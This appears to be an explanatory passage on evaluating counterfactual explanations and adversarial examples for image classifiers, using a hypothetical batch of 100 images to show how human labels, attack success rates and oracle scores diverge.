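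Many user studies don't test whether people understand the classifier. For *DiG-IN* (2023), 30 volunteers compared counterfactuals from two methods, shown beside the original image and four real images of the target class. The researchers first discarded cases where either method left the classifier less than 80% confident of that class. Such a study can show which images people prefer, but not whether they could predict what the classifier will do next.

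A prediction test also needs images that the classifier gets wrong. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, people can predict nearly all its answers by labelling the images themselves, without learning anything about the classifier.

### One batch, scored both ways

In a hypothetical example, a program makes 100 images, and 98 of them change the classifier's answer to the target class. People label those 98 and see the target class in 40, the source class in 45 and neither in 13.

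| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success without human labels | 98 of 100 | 98% |
| Attack success when people must still see the source class | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| Flip rate of an explanation method | 98 of 100 | 98% |
| Oracle score, if the oracle always agrees with people | 40 of 98 | 41% |
| Oracle score, if 20 of the 45 source-class images also fool the oracle | 60 of 98 | 61% |

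Without human labels, an attack paper and an explanation paper would both report a 98% success rate. With labels, the attack paper would count only the 45 images that still show the source class, and the explanation paper would count only the 40 that show the target class. A bad oracle would make the explanation method look better, because it would count the 20 images that fool it as real changes of class.

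If people clearly see a third class in 5 of the 13 remaining images, the classifier is wrong about those as well, and the batch contains 50 unrestricted adversarial examples. The other 8 have no clear label, so they can't count as mistakes.

The 45 images that still show the source class may be the most useful to an engineer. Suppose people can see a changed background in 30 of them and no change in the other 15. Those 15 show that the classifier is fragile, but not which visible feature it uses. The 30 with changed backgrounds suggest that the classifier uses the background as a shortcut, but an oracle that agrees with people would reject all 30.
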